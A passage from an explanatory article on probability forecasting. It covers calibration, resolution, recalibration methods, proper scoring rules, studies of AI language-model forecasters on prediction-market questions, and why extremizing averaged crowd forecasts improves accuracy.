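Those who put resolution first argue that poor calibration is easier to correct than a lack of knowledge. In 1983 the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg defined precisely what it means for one calibrated forecaster to know more than another. They called forecaster X at least as refined as forecaster Y if someone who sees only X's forecasts could imitate Y's by adding random noise. The imitation must be calibrated and must use each probability as often as Y does.

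C, for example, says 15% on half the questions and 65% on the other half. Suppose a less informed forecaster, also perfectly calibrated, says 30% on half and 50% on the other half. Someone could imitate this forecaster by adding random noise to C's forecasts. When C says 15%, the imitator says 30% with probability 0.7 and 50% otherwise. When C says 65%, the imitator says 30% with probability 0.3 and 50% otherwise. Events given 30% then happen 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 65% = 30% of the time, and events given 50% happen half the time. Nobody could recover C's forecasts from the weaker ones in this way, because random noise cannot separate questions to which the weaker forecaster gave the same probability.

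When X is at least as refined as Y, X does at least as well on every proper score. But many pairs of forecasters can't be ordered this way. The previous section compared one forecaster who finds 20 certain events among 200 questions with another who splits the questions into two halves, in which 25% and 55% of the events happen. The first forecaster's other 180 events happen 33% of the time. Neither forecaster can imitate the other, because mixing groups at 33% and 100% can't produce one at 25%, and mixing groups at 25% and 55% can't produce one at 100%. RES is higher for the first forecaster, but someone who acts on any chance above 30% would do better with the second, who identifies 100 questions to ignore.

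### Removing miscalibration as outcomes arrive

An analyst can easily recalibrate forecasts in hindsight by replacing each one with how often the event happened when that forecast was given. Foster and Hart (2022) ask in *Calibeating* whether someone can do as well while the outcomes are still coming in. Their simplest method replaces each forecast with the average outcome from the previous times the forecaster gave the same number. If it has rained on 40% of past days with a 70% forecast, the method changes the next 70% forecast to 40%.

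Foster and Hart prove that, in the long run, the corrected forecasts' Brier score is lower than the original by at least the original REL. The name "calibeating" combines "calibrate" and "beat". The result holds for any sequence of forecasts and outcomes, even one that an opponent chose to defeat the method. The method uses the forecasts only to sort questions into groups, so labels such as "red day" and "blue day" would work equally well. The corrected forecasts need not be calibrated themselves, but Foster and Hart also give a randomized version that guarantees calibration. Gupta and Ramdas credit a 2017 paper by Kuleshov and Ermon with much of the same idea.

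The guarantee takes time to become useful. For yes-or-no questions and a forecaster who uses k different probabilities, the corrected score after t questions exceeds the score from perfect hindsight by at most

k(ln t + 1)/t

With 11 possible forecasts (0%, 10% and so on up to 100%), this limit is 0.087 after 1,000 questions and 0.011 after 10,000.

The penalty is usually smaller when nobody is choosing the outcomes to make the forecasts fail. Suppose B's 200 questions arrive one at a time, and events in B's two groups have true chances of 10% and 70%. If each forecast value is left uncorrected the first time it appears, the resulting forecasts have an expected Brier score of about 0.158, compared with 0.1925 for B's original forecasts and 0.15 for someone who knew the two chances from the start.

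### Refine, then calibrate

Developers can also put resolution first while they are building a model. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, study models that classify images or rows of data. Developers usually train such a model over many passes through its training data and keep the version with the lowest loss on separate validation data. That loss is often the log score, which combines miscalibration with what Berta and colleagues call refinement error, the loss left after the best possible recalibration. For the Brier score, refinement error is UNC − RES, so lower refinement error means higher resolution.

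Calibration error and discrimination error often reach their lowest points at different times in training. As a model learns to separate its training examples almost perfectly, it grows more confident, and it may become overconfident on new examples while its discrimination is still improving. The version with the lowest total loss is a compromise, with neither the best calibration nor the best discrimination.

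Berta and colleagues instead recalibrate the model with temperature scaling after every pass, keep the version with the lowest recalibrated loss, and use its recalibrated probabilities. For yes-or-no questions, temperature scaling is Platt scaling without the added number. They tested the method with two image models on three datasets, training each model ten times per dataset. Whichever way they chose the version, they applied temperature scaling to it, so the differences in the table come only from the choice.

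| Dataset and model | Log score, chosen by loss | Log score, chosen by recalibrated loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The gains are about 3% on CIFAR-100 and close to zero on SVHN, and they also depend on the score used. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the Brier score fell only from 0.367 to 0.366, and accuracy fell from 73.2% to 73.0%. On CIFAR-10, the same model improved on both measures.

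Berta and colleagues also tried three other kinds of model on 196 tabular datasets. The method helped on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples. Results on smaller datasets were noisy, and the advantage became clear only at around 10,000 examples, of which 1,600 served as validation data. Few forecasting tournaments have that many resolved questions. The experiments also drew training and test examples from the same datasets, whereas next year's political questions may differ from last year's.

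### When there is no record to learn from

Recalibration is easy only for someone who has past outcomes from similar questions. The traveller and the first user of a new AI forecaster have none. Foster and Hart add that even a correction the traveller worked out on one visit may be out of date by the next.

Correcting forecasts using a short record can make them worse. Suppose a forecaster answers 200 questions with 50 different probabilities, using each four times, and every stated probability is exactly correct. If the average variance of outcomes within the groups is 0.15, the expected Brier score is also 0.15. Applying the simple calibeating method after the first use of each probability raises the expected score to about 0.219, because each correction is based on only one to three outcomes. Wider bins or Platt scaling would need less data but would assume more about the shape of the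 errors.

Ranking forecasters by resolution rewards them for the score they could get after recalibration, which may not be possible. This makes sense for a developer who has thousands of resolved questions and plans to recalibrate anyway, but less so for someone who needs to act on the next forecast.

### Sharpness, subject to calibration

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery proposed in 2007 that forecasters should maximize sharpness subject to calibration. Under this principle, a forecaster should move probabilities toward 0 and 1 only as far as they can go while still matching the observed frequencies.

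For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, sharpness and resolution are the same thing, if sharpness means the variance of the forecasts. Each stated probability p then equals the frequency f in its group, and the average forecast equals the base rate b. So

variance of forecasts = Σ w(p − b)² = Σ w(f − b)² = RES

Since REL is 0, the Brier score is UNC minus the variance of the forecasts. C's forecasts of 15% and 65% have a variance of 0.0625, which is also C's RES. So among perfectly calibrated forecasters who answer the same questions, the sharpest has the best Brier score. Berta and colleagues call the RES term "sharpness".

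Without calibration, the same measure rewards unfounded confidence. Carla's coin-toss forecasts had a variance of 0.25, the highest possible, but no covariance with the outcomes. In Yates's decomposition of the Brier score, that variance therefore only made her score worse.

No finite record can prove perfect calibration, so anyone who applies the rule has to decide how much miscalibration to tolerate. Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, let the user set this tolerance as a minimum probability, such as 95%, that the rescaled forecasts are calibrated. They then search for the Platt scaling that spreads the forecasts as widely as possible while meeting that minimum. They calculate the probability by comparing two hypotheses that start out equally likely, one that the rescaled forecasts need no adjustment and the other that they need further Platt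 scaling.

They tested the method on FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for all 868 regular-season games of the 2020–21 National Hockey League season, in which the home team won 53% of the time. For comparison, they created a forecaster that picked probabilities at random from about the same range as FiveThirtyEight's.

| Forecasts | Range | Standard deviation | Probability of calibration | Brier score |
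| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FiveThirtyEight, original | 26–78% | 0.091 | 99.0% | 0.236 |
| FiveThirtyEight, best fit | 18–84% | 0.124 | 99.9% | 0.235 |
| FiveThirtyEight, boldest at 95% | 10–91% | 0.165 | 95.0% | 0.233 |
| Random, original | 26–77% | 0.146 | 0.0% | 0.267 |
| Random, best fit | 51–56% | 0.011 | 99.9% | 0.249 |
| Random, boldest at 95% | 43–64% | 0.058 | 95.0% | 0.251 |

The method spread out FiveThirtyEight's forecasts but moved the random ones toward the base rate, so it doesn't make all forecasts bolder regardless of quality. The AUC stayed at 0.65 for FiveThirtyEight and 0.51 for the random forecaster, as it must under Platt scaling, so FiveThirtyEight's bolder forecasts contain no new information about hockey.

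The evidence that the boldest version is better is also thin. Guthrie and Franck elsewhere give FiveThirtyEight's original Brier score as 0.2346, which would roughly halve the improvement in the table. The log score got worse, by about 0.002 per game. This follows from the fall in Guthrie and Franck's probability of calibration from 99.0% to 95% on 868 games, because among rescaled versions of the same forecasts that probability falls exactly when the log score worsens. The best fit is easier to defend, since it suggests that FiveThirtyEight was somewhat too cautious, and correcting that is ordinary recalibration. Going further raises the highest forecast from 84% to 91%, which someone placing a bet might take literally.

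The 95% limit also allows the most stretching when there are few outcomes, because even badly stretched forecasts can then look calibrated. In Guthrie and Franck's simulations, the added boldness shrank as the number of questions grew.

### A proper score alone

A proper score avoids some of these problems. Carla can't improve her expected score by bluffing, and a hedging forecaster who knows nothing gets no credit for discrimination. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of experts than calibration alone. The Brier score also measures the forecasts as stated, without assuming that someone will correct them later.

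The Brier score gives its reliability and resolution terms equal weight, so adding 0.01 to the reliability term worsens the score as much as taking 0.01 from the resolution term. This weighting reflects an assumption about users. Suppose a user acts whenever the forecast is above a threshold θ, and loses θ from a false alarm and 1 − θ from a missed event. As Dimitriadis and colleagues explain, the Brier score is twice this user's average loss when all thresholds between 0 and 1 count equally. The log score weights each threshold in proportion to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so a threshold of 5% counts about five times as much as one of 50%.

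A real user may have only one probability threshold for acting. Suppose a hospital supplier and a furniture shop use the same forecasts of whether deliveries will be late, and each can take a precaution before any delivery. For the hospital supplier, a missed delay costs 19 times as much as an unnecessary precaution, so it should act when the chance of delay is above 5%. For the furniture shop, the two errors cost the same, so it should act when the chance is above 50%.

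Two forecasters cover the same 1,000 deliveries, of which 200 are late.

- D says 2% for 800 deliveries, of which 80 are late, and 60% for the other 200, of which 120 are late.
- E says 12% for 750 deliveries, of which 90 are late, and 44% for the other 250, of which 110 are late.

E is perfectly calibrated and has a resolution (RES) of 0.019. D has a small reliability error (REL) of 0.005, but its resolution is 0.040, so D has the better Brier score. The table gives each company's total cost, counting an unnecessary precaution as 1.

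| Forecaster | Brier score | Cost to hospital supplier | Cost to furniture shop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 0.125 | 1,600 | 160 |
| E | 0.141 | 800 | 200 |
| D, recalibrated | 0.120 | 800 | 160 |

The hospital supplier pays twice as much with D's forecasts as with E's. D gives 800 deliveries a 2% chance of delay when it should have given 10%, so the supplier takes no precautions on them and misses 80 delays, which cost 19 each. It also takes 80 unnecessary precautions at 1 each, bringing the total to 1,600. With E, it takes precautions on every delivery and pays 800 for the 800 unnecessary ones. D's better discrimination doesn't help this company, because even if D's forecasts were recalibrated, it would still do best by taking precautions every time.

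For the furniture shop, D's miscalibration is harmless, because 2% and 10% are both far below 50%. D's discrimination saves the shop money, while E never gives a forecast high enough for it to act on. The Brier score therefore gives D's miscalibration too little weight for the hospital supplier and too much for the furniture shop. The log score ranks E ahead of D, at 0.447 against 0.462, which suits the hospital supplier but not the furniture shop.

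A company that knows its threshold can compare forecasters by their cost at that threshold, but this cost depends only on which side of the threshold each forecast falls. The hospital supplier would pay the same if D's 2% forecasts were 6%, 10% or 49%, so a forecaster judged only by that cost would have no reason to choose the correct probability among them.

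## Are AI forecasters weaker at calibration or at discrimination?

Most measurements so far suggest that AI forecasters are weaker at discrimination. Perfect recalibration would usually improve the Brier scores of the language models in these studies by only 0.01 to 0.03, the value of REL. The possible gain from better discrimination is harder to measure, because part of the gap between RES and UNC is due to chance that nobody could have predicted. The best available benchmark is another forecaster who did better on the same questions, or the same model with more information.

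### Language models without search

Li and colleagues drew 3,000 binary questions from more than 600,000 resolved markets on Polymarket, a prediction market. The models saw only the text of each question, with no search results or prices. Half of the questions resolved by the end of 2024, before the training data of the four Claude models in the study ended. The other half resolved from 30 June 2025 onward, mostly after that point. Li and colleagues publish Murphy's split for one model, Claude Opus:

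| Term | Earlier questions | Later questions | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REL | 0.023 | 0.012 | −0.011 |
| RES | 0.048 | 0.034 | −0.014 |
| UNC | 0.233 | 0.215 | −0.018 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 | −0.014 |

The Brier score improved even though discrimination got worse. The drop in RES added 0.014 to the score, and better calibration subtracted only 0.011. The net improvement came from UNC. The later outcomes were less evenly split (about 69 to 31, compared with 63 to 37), which helps every forecaster, including one who always states the base rate. Opus beat that constant forecast by 0.025 on the earlier questions and by 0.022 on the later ones, so it had become slightly less useful.

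Dividing resolution (RES) by uncertainty (UNC), its maximum, allows a rough comparison between question sets. Opus's ratio fell from 21% to 16%. Perfect recalibration would have improved its later score only from 0.193 to 0.181.

Memory is a likely reason for the drop in RES. On the earlier questions, the Claude models did at least as well on the most heavily traded third of markets as on the least traded third. On the later questions, they did worse on the most heavily traded third. One would expect this pattern if the models had read about the outcomes of famous events. But the two halves contain different questions, and the earlier and later 95% intervals overlap for both REL and RES, so the change could also be due to the question mix or chance.

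Li and colleagues tested two versions, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6, and do not say which version's scores they split. The score of 0.193 on the later questions is closest to that of Opus 4.6, which scored 0.192 on them, but the score of 0.207 on the earlier questions matches neither version, since both scored 0.211. Both are now older models, and neither could look anything up.

The six models in the study, four Claude and two Qwen, also tended to do badly on the same questions. Li and colleagues correlated the squared errors of each pair of models across questions:

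| Pairs of models | Earlier questions | Later questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude with Claude | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Qwen with Qwen | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Claude with Qwen | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| All pairs | 0.42 | 0.62 |

They suggest that the models all hedge toward the base rate when they don't know the answer. That alone would produce high correlations between their errors, even if the models shared no mistakes about particular events. Two forecasters who say 30% every time both have a squared error of 0.49 when the event happens and 0.09 when it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of 1. The high correlations are therefore partly another sign of weak discrimination. Because the errors are so correlated, averaging these models would remove little of their error.

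### The overconfidence in KalshiBench

By contrast, Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reports "systematic overconfidence" in all five models he tested, with an ECE between 0.12 and 0.40. Only Claude Opus 4.5 beat the base rate. The models answered the 300 questions in his benchmark, KalshiBench, without search. The questions came from the US prediction market Kalshi and resolved in October and November 2025.

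Much of this miscalibration probably comes from a misunderstanding of the prompt. The prompt asked each model for an answer, yes or no, and then for its confidence from 0 to 100 that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times, but only once gave "yes" a probability below 50%. It had apparently stated its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so a confident "no" went into the calculation as a confident "yes". Nel's own tables show how common this was:

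| Model | Answered "no" | Gave "yes" less than 50% | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 |

If GPT-5.2's numbers are confidence in its own answers, it was 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time, so it was overconfident by about 15 percentage points instead of 40. Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning makes calibration worse is also doubtful, because it is based mainly on GPT-5.2.

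Claude Opus 4.5 mostly answered the prompt as intended, and its overconfidence looks real. Of 36 events it put at around 5%, 7 happened, and of 20 it put at around 95%, only 14 did. Nel's bins give a REL of 0.020, a RES of 0.034 and a UNC of 0.241. Ferro and Fricker's small-sample correction lowers REL to about 0.013 and RES to about 0.027. These values are close to those for Opus on the later Polymarket questions, although the exchange and the model version were different. Recalibration would help both models a little, but they would still be poor at separating questions that resolve yes from those that resolve no.

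Asking for confidence in an answer is a legitimate method if the analysis matches it, but it changes what discrimination means. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say (2026)* scores each prediction as an answer plus a confidence that the answer is correct, and its AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives half the questions a 70% chance of resolving yes and the other half a 30% chance. The AUC for separating yes outcomes from no outcomes is 0.70. But the forecaster answers yes to the first half and no to the second, with 70% confidence every time, so the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones is 0.50. Readers comparing AUCs across papers need to check which of the two each paper reports.

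### False memories

A model without search relies on what it remembers. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, tested how memory errors relate to forecasting errors in Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They first asked the models to recall the outcomes of 1,300 markets from 2023 and 2024, and sorted the replies into wrong outcomes, right outcomes with factual errors in the supporting details, fully correct recall, and no recall. Then, for each market the models had to forecast, they found the ten most similar past markets and checked how well the model had remembered them.

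Forecasts were worst when models misremembered similar markets. Compared with partly correct recall, a model's squared forecasting error was about 0.020 higher for each of the ten similar markets it remembered wrongly and about 0.007 higher for each one it did not remember at all. Fully correct recall was no better than partly correct recall. The abstract describes the forecasts as covering resolved historical markets, but the results section places them after the models' training cutoffs. If the markets resolved before those cutoffs, the models may have remembered some of the outcomes they were supposed to predict.

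This splits memory errors by type, rather than splitting a Brier score into REL and RES. For markets that were still open and so had no outcomes, Bhaskara and colleagues measured how far each forecast was from the market price. Models with better recall of similar events stayed closer to the price, but a forecast can be far from the price and still be right. They also acknowledge that thin coverage of a topic in the training data could cause both poor recall and poor forecasts.

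False memories can look like a calibration problem even when they mainly hurt discrimination. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 80% to each of 100 events. For 60 of them it relies on a correct memory, and 54 of those happen. For the other 40 it relies on a false memory, and 16 happen. Since 70% of the events happen, the model looks mildly overconfident, and changing every forecast to 70% would improve its Brier score by 0.01. If the model could tell the correct memories from the false ones, and forecast 90% and 40% respectively, the score would improve by a further 0.06.

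### What more information adds

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 something that Li and colleagues withheld, the market's price history. They turned off web search and compared five ways of combining several copies of the model on 100 Polymarket questions:

- In the pipeline, one agent researched the question, a second analysed it and a third gave the forecast.
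- In the ensemble, three agents forecast independently and the system combined their answers.
- In the orchestrator set-up, a planner divided the question among three specialists.
- In the debate, three agents criticised one another's forecasts and revised them.
- In the consensus set-up, three agents revised until they were within five percentage points of one another or had used three rounds.

| Arrangement | REL | RES | Brier score |
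| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipeline | 0.013 | 0.109 | 0.153 |
| Ensemble | 0.020 | 0.110 | 0.159 |
| Orchestrator | 0.025 | 0.112 | 0.162 |
| Debate | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.170 |
| Consensus | 0.026 | 0.094 | 0.181 |

The RES values are about three times those of the Polymarket study, and the prices probably explain most of the difference. The market price from at least 24 hours before each question resolved scored 0.152 alone, so even the best arrangement added nothing to it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also chose questions spread evenly across the range of prices, so a forecaster who copied the price would discriminate well.

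The REL values are weak evidence about calibration. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov used 100 questions and ten bins, and in the earlier example of that size, a perfectly calibrated forecaster had an expected REL of 0.017 from chance alone. Chance probably inflates the RES values by a similar amount.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that making agents agree would reduce discrimination. The consensus arrangement did have the lowest RES, and the debate had the second lowest. But no two arrangements differed significantly in Brier score after a correction for testing ten pairs. The researchers estimated that they would need about 400 to 500 questions to confirm that the consensus arrangement is worse than the others.

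The best evidence on current models with search comes from Wang, Wang and Deng (2026). *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026. Each model answered without tools, with a news archive, with web search, and with both. A separate model removed web pages containing information from after that date.

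Search improved the Brier score of all eight models. The best score without it was about 0.20, and the best with both sources was about 0.17. Wang and colleagues report the ECE but not Murphy's terms, so the split between calibration and discrimination has to be inferred. The 0.03 difference between the best scores is larger than the REL of the Claude models that forecast without search. If the newer models have similar calibration errors, most of the gain must have come from discrimination.

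Models that read more pages per question improved more from search, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across the eight models. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without tools, but it read less than one page per question and improved little. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read the most and improved the most. The sample is small, and nobody randomly assigned the models to read more or less, but the pattern fits a shortage of information better than a problem with stated confidence.

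With or without search, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50% on about a quarter of the questions. Wang and colleagues traced some of these failures through the agents' research logs and found that agents had trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements, followed a public consensus that turned out to be wrong, or applied correct evidence to the wrong case. In the first and third kinds of failure, the agent had useful evidence but used it badly, and adjusting the final probability cannot reliably correct that.

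### Comparison with professional forecasters

Comparing AI forecasters with human ones is a direct test of how much discrimination was possible. In the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus compared the best bot in its tournament with a team of ten professional forecasters on questions that both had answered. The bot searched the news, ran two language models eight times in total, dropped the two most extreme forecasts and averaged the rest. Metaculus used the median of the professionals' forecasts.

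| | Top bot | Professionals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the lowest fifth of forecasts | 7% | 2% |
| Average of the highest fifth of forecasts | 76% | 87% |
| Average forecast for events that happened, minus average for events that didn't | 26 points | 44 points |

Both appeared well calibrated, so Metaculus attributed the professionals' better accuracy to discrimination. They made more extreme forecasts and knew enough to justify them.

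The last row can be translated into Murphy's terms. Call the difference D. The covariance between forecasts and outcomes always equals UNC × D, and for a perfectly calibrated forecaster it also equals RES. So

D = RES / UNC

If both were exactly calibrated, the bot's RES was therefore 26% of UNC and the professionals' was 44%. About a third of the questions resolved yes, so UNC was about 0.22 and the gap in RES was about 0.04. This gap is two or three times what the Claude models without search would have gained from perfect recalibration. But the bot and the professionals were only approximately calibrated, and the professionals' lead in overall score was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.079).

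Metaculus thought the professionals were generally better at finding information. One question asked whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of 2024. The bot put Nvidia's value at $1.2 trillion and gave a 3% chance. The professionals knew it was worth $3.6 trillion and gave 72%. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot scored better on this question despite having the wrong value.

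The overall gap has since almost disappeared. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points per question, whereas the single bot in late 2024 trailed by 8.9. If the 2024 bot was as well calibrated as it looked, better discrimination probably explains most of the improvement.

Nel instead compares his models with superforecasters, who he says have an ECE of about 0.03 to 0.05. He gives no source for that range, and it would be a misleading target for his test because, with 300 questions in ten equal groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance. About half of Claude Opus 4.5's 0.12 could therefore be noise.

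### Why some studies find overconfidence and others hedging

Nel found models that were too confident, while Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge toward 50%. Both suspect the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Nel suggests that people prefer confident answers, but Alur and colleagues think the training makes models cautious. The training may have either effect, but both findings could also be right even if the models' forecasts were equally far from 50%.

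Whether a forecast is overconfident or hedged depends on how much information the forecaster has. Suppose a model gives 20% on half its questions and 80% on the other half. Without search, it might separate the questions poorly, so that 35% of the first group and 65% of the second resolve yes, which makes its forecasts too extreme. With search, the frequencies might be 10% and 90%, and the same forecasts would be too cautious. Nel's models had no search, while the system built by Alur and colleagues did. A model that got more information from search but didn't make its forecasts more extreme would move from overconfidence to hedging.

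Averaging works in the same direction, because the average of several forecasts is less extreme than most of them. In the third quarter of 2024, the Metaculus bot team was the median of nine bots and looked underconfident. In the fourth quarter, the team was the single best bot and looked well calibrated. But that bot's prompt also included statements that the models had been overconfident in the past and that 35% of Metaculus questions resolve yes. Metaculus also deliberately chose more uncertain questions that quarter, and harder questions push any given set of forecasts toward looking overconfident. The change in calibration has at least three possible explanations, and the results of the two tournaments aren't enough to separate them.

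Cautious forecasts can also score badly. *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, the Metaculus report on the third quarter, found that the bot team had forecast only 70% to 75% on the five questions where it did worst relative to the professionals. All five resolved no, and the professionals had given much lower probabilities. Less confidence would have reduced the bots' losses, but the main problem was that their forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%.

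Prompts can shift forecasts in one direction regardless of the evidence. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots tells the model that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That should help when most questions ask about a change that doesn't happen, but it could make forecasts too low on a set where half the questions resolve yes. Nel's prompt simply told models to be calibrated, and Claude Opus 4.5 was still overconfident at both ends of the probability scale.

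Models still differ on the same task. In *rTaste (2026)*, AI agents designed small research tests and forecast events that they had registered in advance. Muse Spark 1.3 and three GPT-6 models (Astra, Luna and 6.1 Sol) gave these events higher probabilities than their observed frequencies, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave lower ones. This kind of error shifts all the forecasts up or down, whereas hedging pulls them toward the middle, and a model can make both errors at once. Reports that simply call a model "overconfident" often don't specify which error it made.

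Developers can also train models to give calibrated probabilities. Wang and colleagues included two such models, JEV 1.13.0 and StartLux-Decision 27B, neither of which used search. Both scored about as well as always forecasting 50%, and much worse than the leading agents that could search.

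## Why does pushing a crowd's average toward 0 or 1 often improve it?

An average of several forecasts is often more accurate than a single one, but it tends to be underconfident. The Metaculus bot team appeared to have this problem when its forecast was the median of nine bots. A common remedy is extremizing, which moves the average away from a central value, toward 0 or 1. Extremizing can help even when every forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

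### Three people with a clue each

Suppose every question in a set has a 50% chance of resolving yes before anyone looks into it. Three people each find one clue per question, and each clue points to the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the others. Each person says 70% when their clue points to yes and 30% when it points to no, so all three are perfectly calibrated.

If all three clues point to yes, the average forecast is 70%, but someone who saw all three should be much more confident. Each clue multiplies the odds of yes by 0.7/0.3 = 7/3. The odds start at 1 to 1, so three clues raise them to (7/3)³, or 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 92.7%. In log-odds, one clue adds 0.85 and three add 2.54, so the right forecast has three times the log-odds of the average.

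| Clues pointing to yes | Share of questions | Average forecast | Forecast from all the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 18.5% | 70% | 92.7% |
| 2 | 31.5% | 56.7% | 70% |
| 1 | 31.5% | 43.3% | 30% |
| 0 | 18.5% | 30% | 7.3% |

Averaging raises resolution (RES) from 0.040 for one person to 0.093, because the average separates four kinds of question while each person separates only two. But every average in the table is too close to 50%, so the reliability error (REL) rises from 0 to 0.030. The Brier score still improves from 0.210 to 0.188, and replacing each average with the forecast in the last column would improve it further, to 0.157.

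Now suppose all three people found the same clue. Their average contains no more information than one forecast, and 70% is the right answer. Tripling the log-odds would assign a probability of 92.7% to events that happen 70% of the time. The Brier score would be 0.262, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

On a single question, three forecasts of 70% look the same whether the forecasters share their evidence or each have different evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a coin drawn at random from a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. A forecaster who sees the coin land heads once should give a 2/3 chance that it has two heads. If two forecasters saw the same flip, the right combined forecast is still 2/3, but if they saw different flips of that coin, both heads,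 it is 4/5. Choosing between these answers requires knowing or assuming how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps.

A longer record gives some indication of whether people share a clue or have independent ones. People who always share a clue agree on every question, while the three people with independent clues would all agree on only 37% of questions.

### Why the average can't be calibrated

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and not sharp enough, as long as at least two different forecasts have some weight.

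If each member of a crowd is perfectly calibrated, the covariance between that member's forecasts and the outcomes equals the variance of the forecasts. The covariance between the crowd's average forecast and the outcomes is the average of the members' covariances, so it equals the average of their variances. But whenever the members disagree, the variance of the average forecast is smaller than that average, because their disagreements partly cancel. The average forecast's covariance with the outcomes is therefore larger than its variance, so it isn't calibrated, and its values need to spread further from the base rate.

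How much further depends on the correlation between the forecasts. Suppose n calibrated forecasters are equally good, and the forecasts of any two have correlation ρ. Among corrections that multiply the average's distance from the base rate by a constant, the one with the best expected Brier score multiplies it by

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) derives weights for equally informed experts that contain the same expression. In the three-clue example, ρ is 0.16 and the best multiplier is 2.27. The factor of three in that example applies to log-odds rather than distances between probabilities. When all three people have the same clue, ρ and the multiplier are both 1, so the average should stay where it is.

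*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) extends the theorem to forecasts of quantities such as economic growth, and also explains the problem in terms of how much forecasts vary. A calibrated forecast that uses everything the crowd knows must vary at least as much as the forecasts of the crowd's best-informed member. But an average never varies more than the most variable forecast in it, so it can't make full use of the crowd's information unless one member knows everything the others know. The median has a similar problem.

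### Noise and unshared information

Real forecasters also make random errors. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron et al., 2014) distinguishes the effect of these errors from the effect of unshared information.

Random errors push an average toward 50% because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, and three people read it with errors of −2, 0 and +2 in log-odds. They say 72%, 95% and 99.3%. The errors cancel in log-odds but not in probabilities, because the highest forecast can be at most five percentage points too high, while the lowest is 23 points too low. The average is therefore 89%, although the median and the probability that corresponds to the average log-odds are both still 95%.

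A sensible forecaster who knows only part of the evidence stays closer to the base rate than one who knows all of it. When many such forecasters lean the same way for different reasons, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than any one of them has. If three people with independent clues all say 70%, the average, the median and the average log-odds are all 70%, which is too low.

Baron and colleagues found that one formula can roughly correct the distortions from both random errors and unshared information, with different settings for the mean and the median. Random errors don't distort the median in this way, so its correction mainly reflects unshared information. Any additional correction for the mean reflects random errors.

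If people disagree because of random errors, the errors should cancel, but if they disagree because they know different things, their evidence should add up. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these effects in four years of geopolitical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in the IARPA tournament described earlier. They fitted a model that divides forecasting error into bias, noise and missing information. Simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and a Bayesian method also reduced bias and extracted more information, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from people knowing different things.

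This result is compatible with the higher RES in the three-clue example. The model measures information by the covariance between a forecaster's signal and the outcome, and averaging signals doesn't increase that covariance. In the example, it is 0.04 for the average, the same as for each person. The additional information is in how the average ranks the questions, and the average needs a correction to turn that ranking into good probabilities.

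### The log-odds formula

The most common way to extremize starts with the average log-odds of the n forecasts:

L = (1/n) Σ log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

It then multiplies L by a factor a and converts the result back into a probability:

extremized forecast = 1 / (1 + e^(−aL))

A factor of 1 leaves the combined forecast unchanged, a larger factor moves it away from 50%, and a factor between 0 and 1 moves it toward 50%. In the three-clue example, a = 3 gives exactly the right forecast in every row of the table.

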